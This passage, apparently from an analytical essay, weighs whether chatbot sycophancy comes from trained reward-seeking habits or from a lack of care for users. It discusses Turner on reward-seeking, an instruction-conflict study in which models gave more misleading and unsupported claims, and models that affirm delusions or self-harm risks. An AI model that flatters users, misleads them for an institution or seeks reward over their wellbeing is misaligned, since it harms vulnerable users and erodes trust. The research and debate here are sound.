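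Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that training couldn't strengthen a model's thoughts about reward because the model would know nothing about reward early in reinforcement learning. He now accepts that language models have already read about reward by then, and he thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to. He adds that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that even the phrase "to get higher reward" in a model's reasoning may only refer to doing well.

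*Two notions of a goal* separates the process that shapes an agent from the dispositions that process leaves behind. If training stops before the chatbot's release, the two are easy to tell apart, because only the dispositions are at work in conversation. In people they operate together, since a doctor keeps learning from patients' reactions. This limits the human comparisons, because the doctor has an incentive when ordering the scan, while the chatbot usually has only a habit that an incentive once produced. The incentive belongs to the training process and to the company that keeps using it.

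A company can still give a chatbot something like a conflict of interest through its instructions. Liang and colleagues told several models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests. All four kinds of misleading language they measured became more common, and unsupported claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had received no new training. Because the conflict was in the instructions, they could act on it without having been trained to have interests of their own.

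### One fault or two

If an incentive in training produced a habit that affects the conversation, "incentive conflict" and "missing care" may describe different stages of the same process. Both explanations can be correct, just as a man may limp because he broke his leg as a child and because one leg is now shorter than the other. A model that ranks approval above the user's good lacks care in the second sense, and its reward history explains how it became that way.

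This reply is right about many cases, but the two explanations are not identical. A model could also lack care because its developers never trained it to protect anyone, and it might then have no tendency either to please or to help in a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B may be an example, since it was among both the least agreeable and the least protective models in the replayed conversations. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm more than any other model but still affirmed users often. If agreeableness were only a lack of care, the two should not vary so independently.

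A trained habit could also override care that the model still has. If so, weakening the habit should make the model more protective, whereas a model without such care should become only neutral or cold. Existing results are mixed. When researchers kept Qwen 3 32B close to its usual assistant persona, the model stopped supporting a user's delusion and nudged him towards healthier behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues weakened Claude's loving direction, the reply became colder and no longer advised the user to talk to someone. Each result comes from a single conversation, and the models and methods differ. Repeating such tests across many conversations would distinguish the explanations better than collecting more examples of flattery.

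How far a habit of pleasing differs from a lack of care depends on what "care" means. If care is a feeling, lacking it is clearly different from having a habit of pleasing. But that lack explains little, because people who feel concern for someone can still flatter them, and because a lack shared by every model can't account for the differences between models. If a lack of care means that the user's good has no influence on what a model does, it is a distinct explanation that could turn out to be false. Such a model would endorse a dangerous plan as readily as a weak poem if both earned the same approval.

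A habit of pleasing and a lack of care are the same explanation if lacking care means only that the user's good influences the model too little to outweigh approval. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect such a model to fail in new ways after retraining, while someone who blames the reward would expect a better reward to help more widely. They disagree about how far training generalises, and defining care this way doesn't settle that.

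A lack of competence is separate from a lack of care under the first of these meanings, and mostly separate under the others. A model that can't recognise mania may fail a user no matter how much weight it would give to their wellbeing. But people who care about someone also try to find out how they are. A friend who hears that someone has stopped taking their medication and has never felt so awake will probably ask about sleep before deciding whether this is good news. If care includes that effort, a chatbot that could have asked and didn't may lack care as well as competence.
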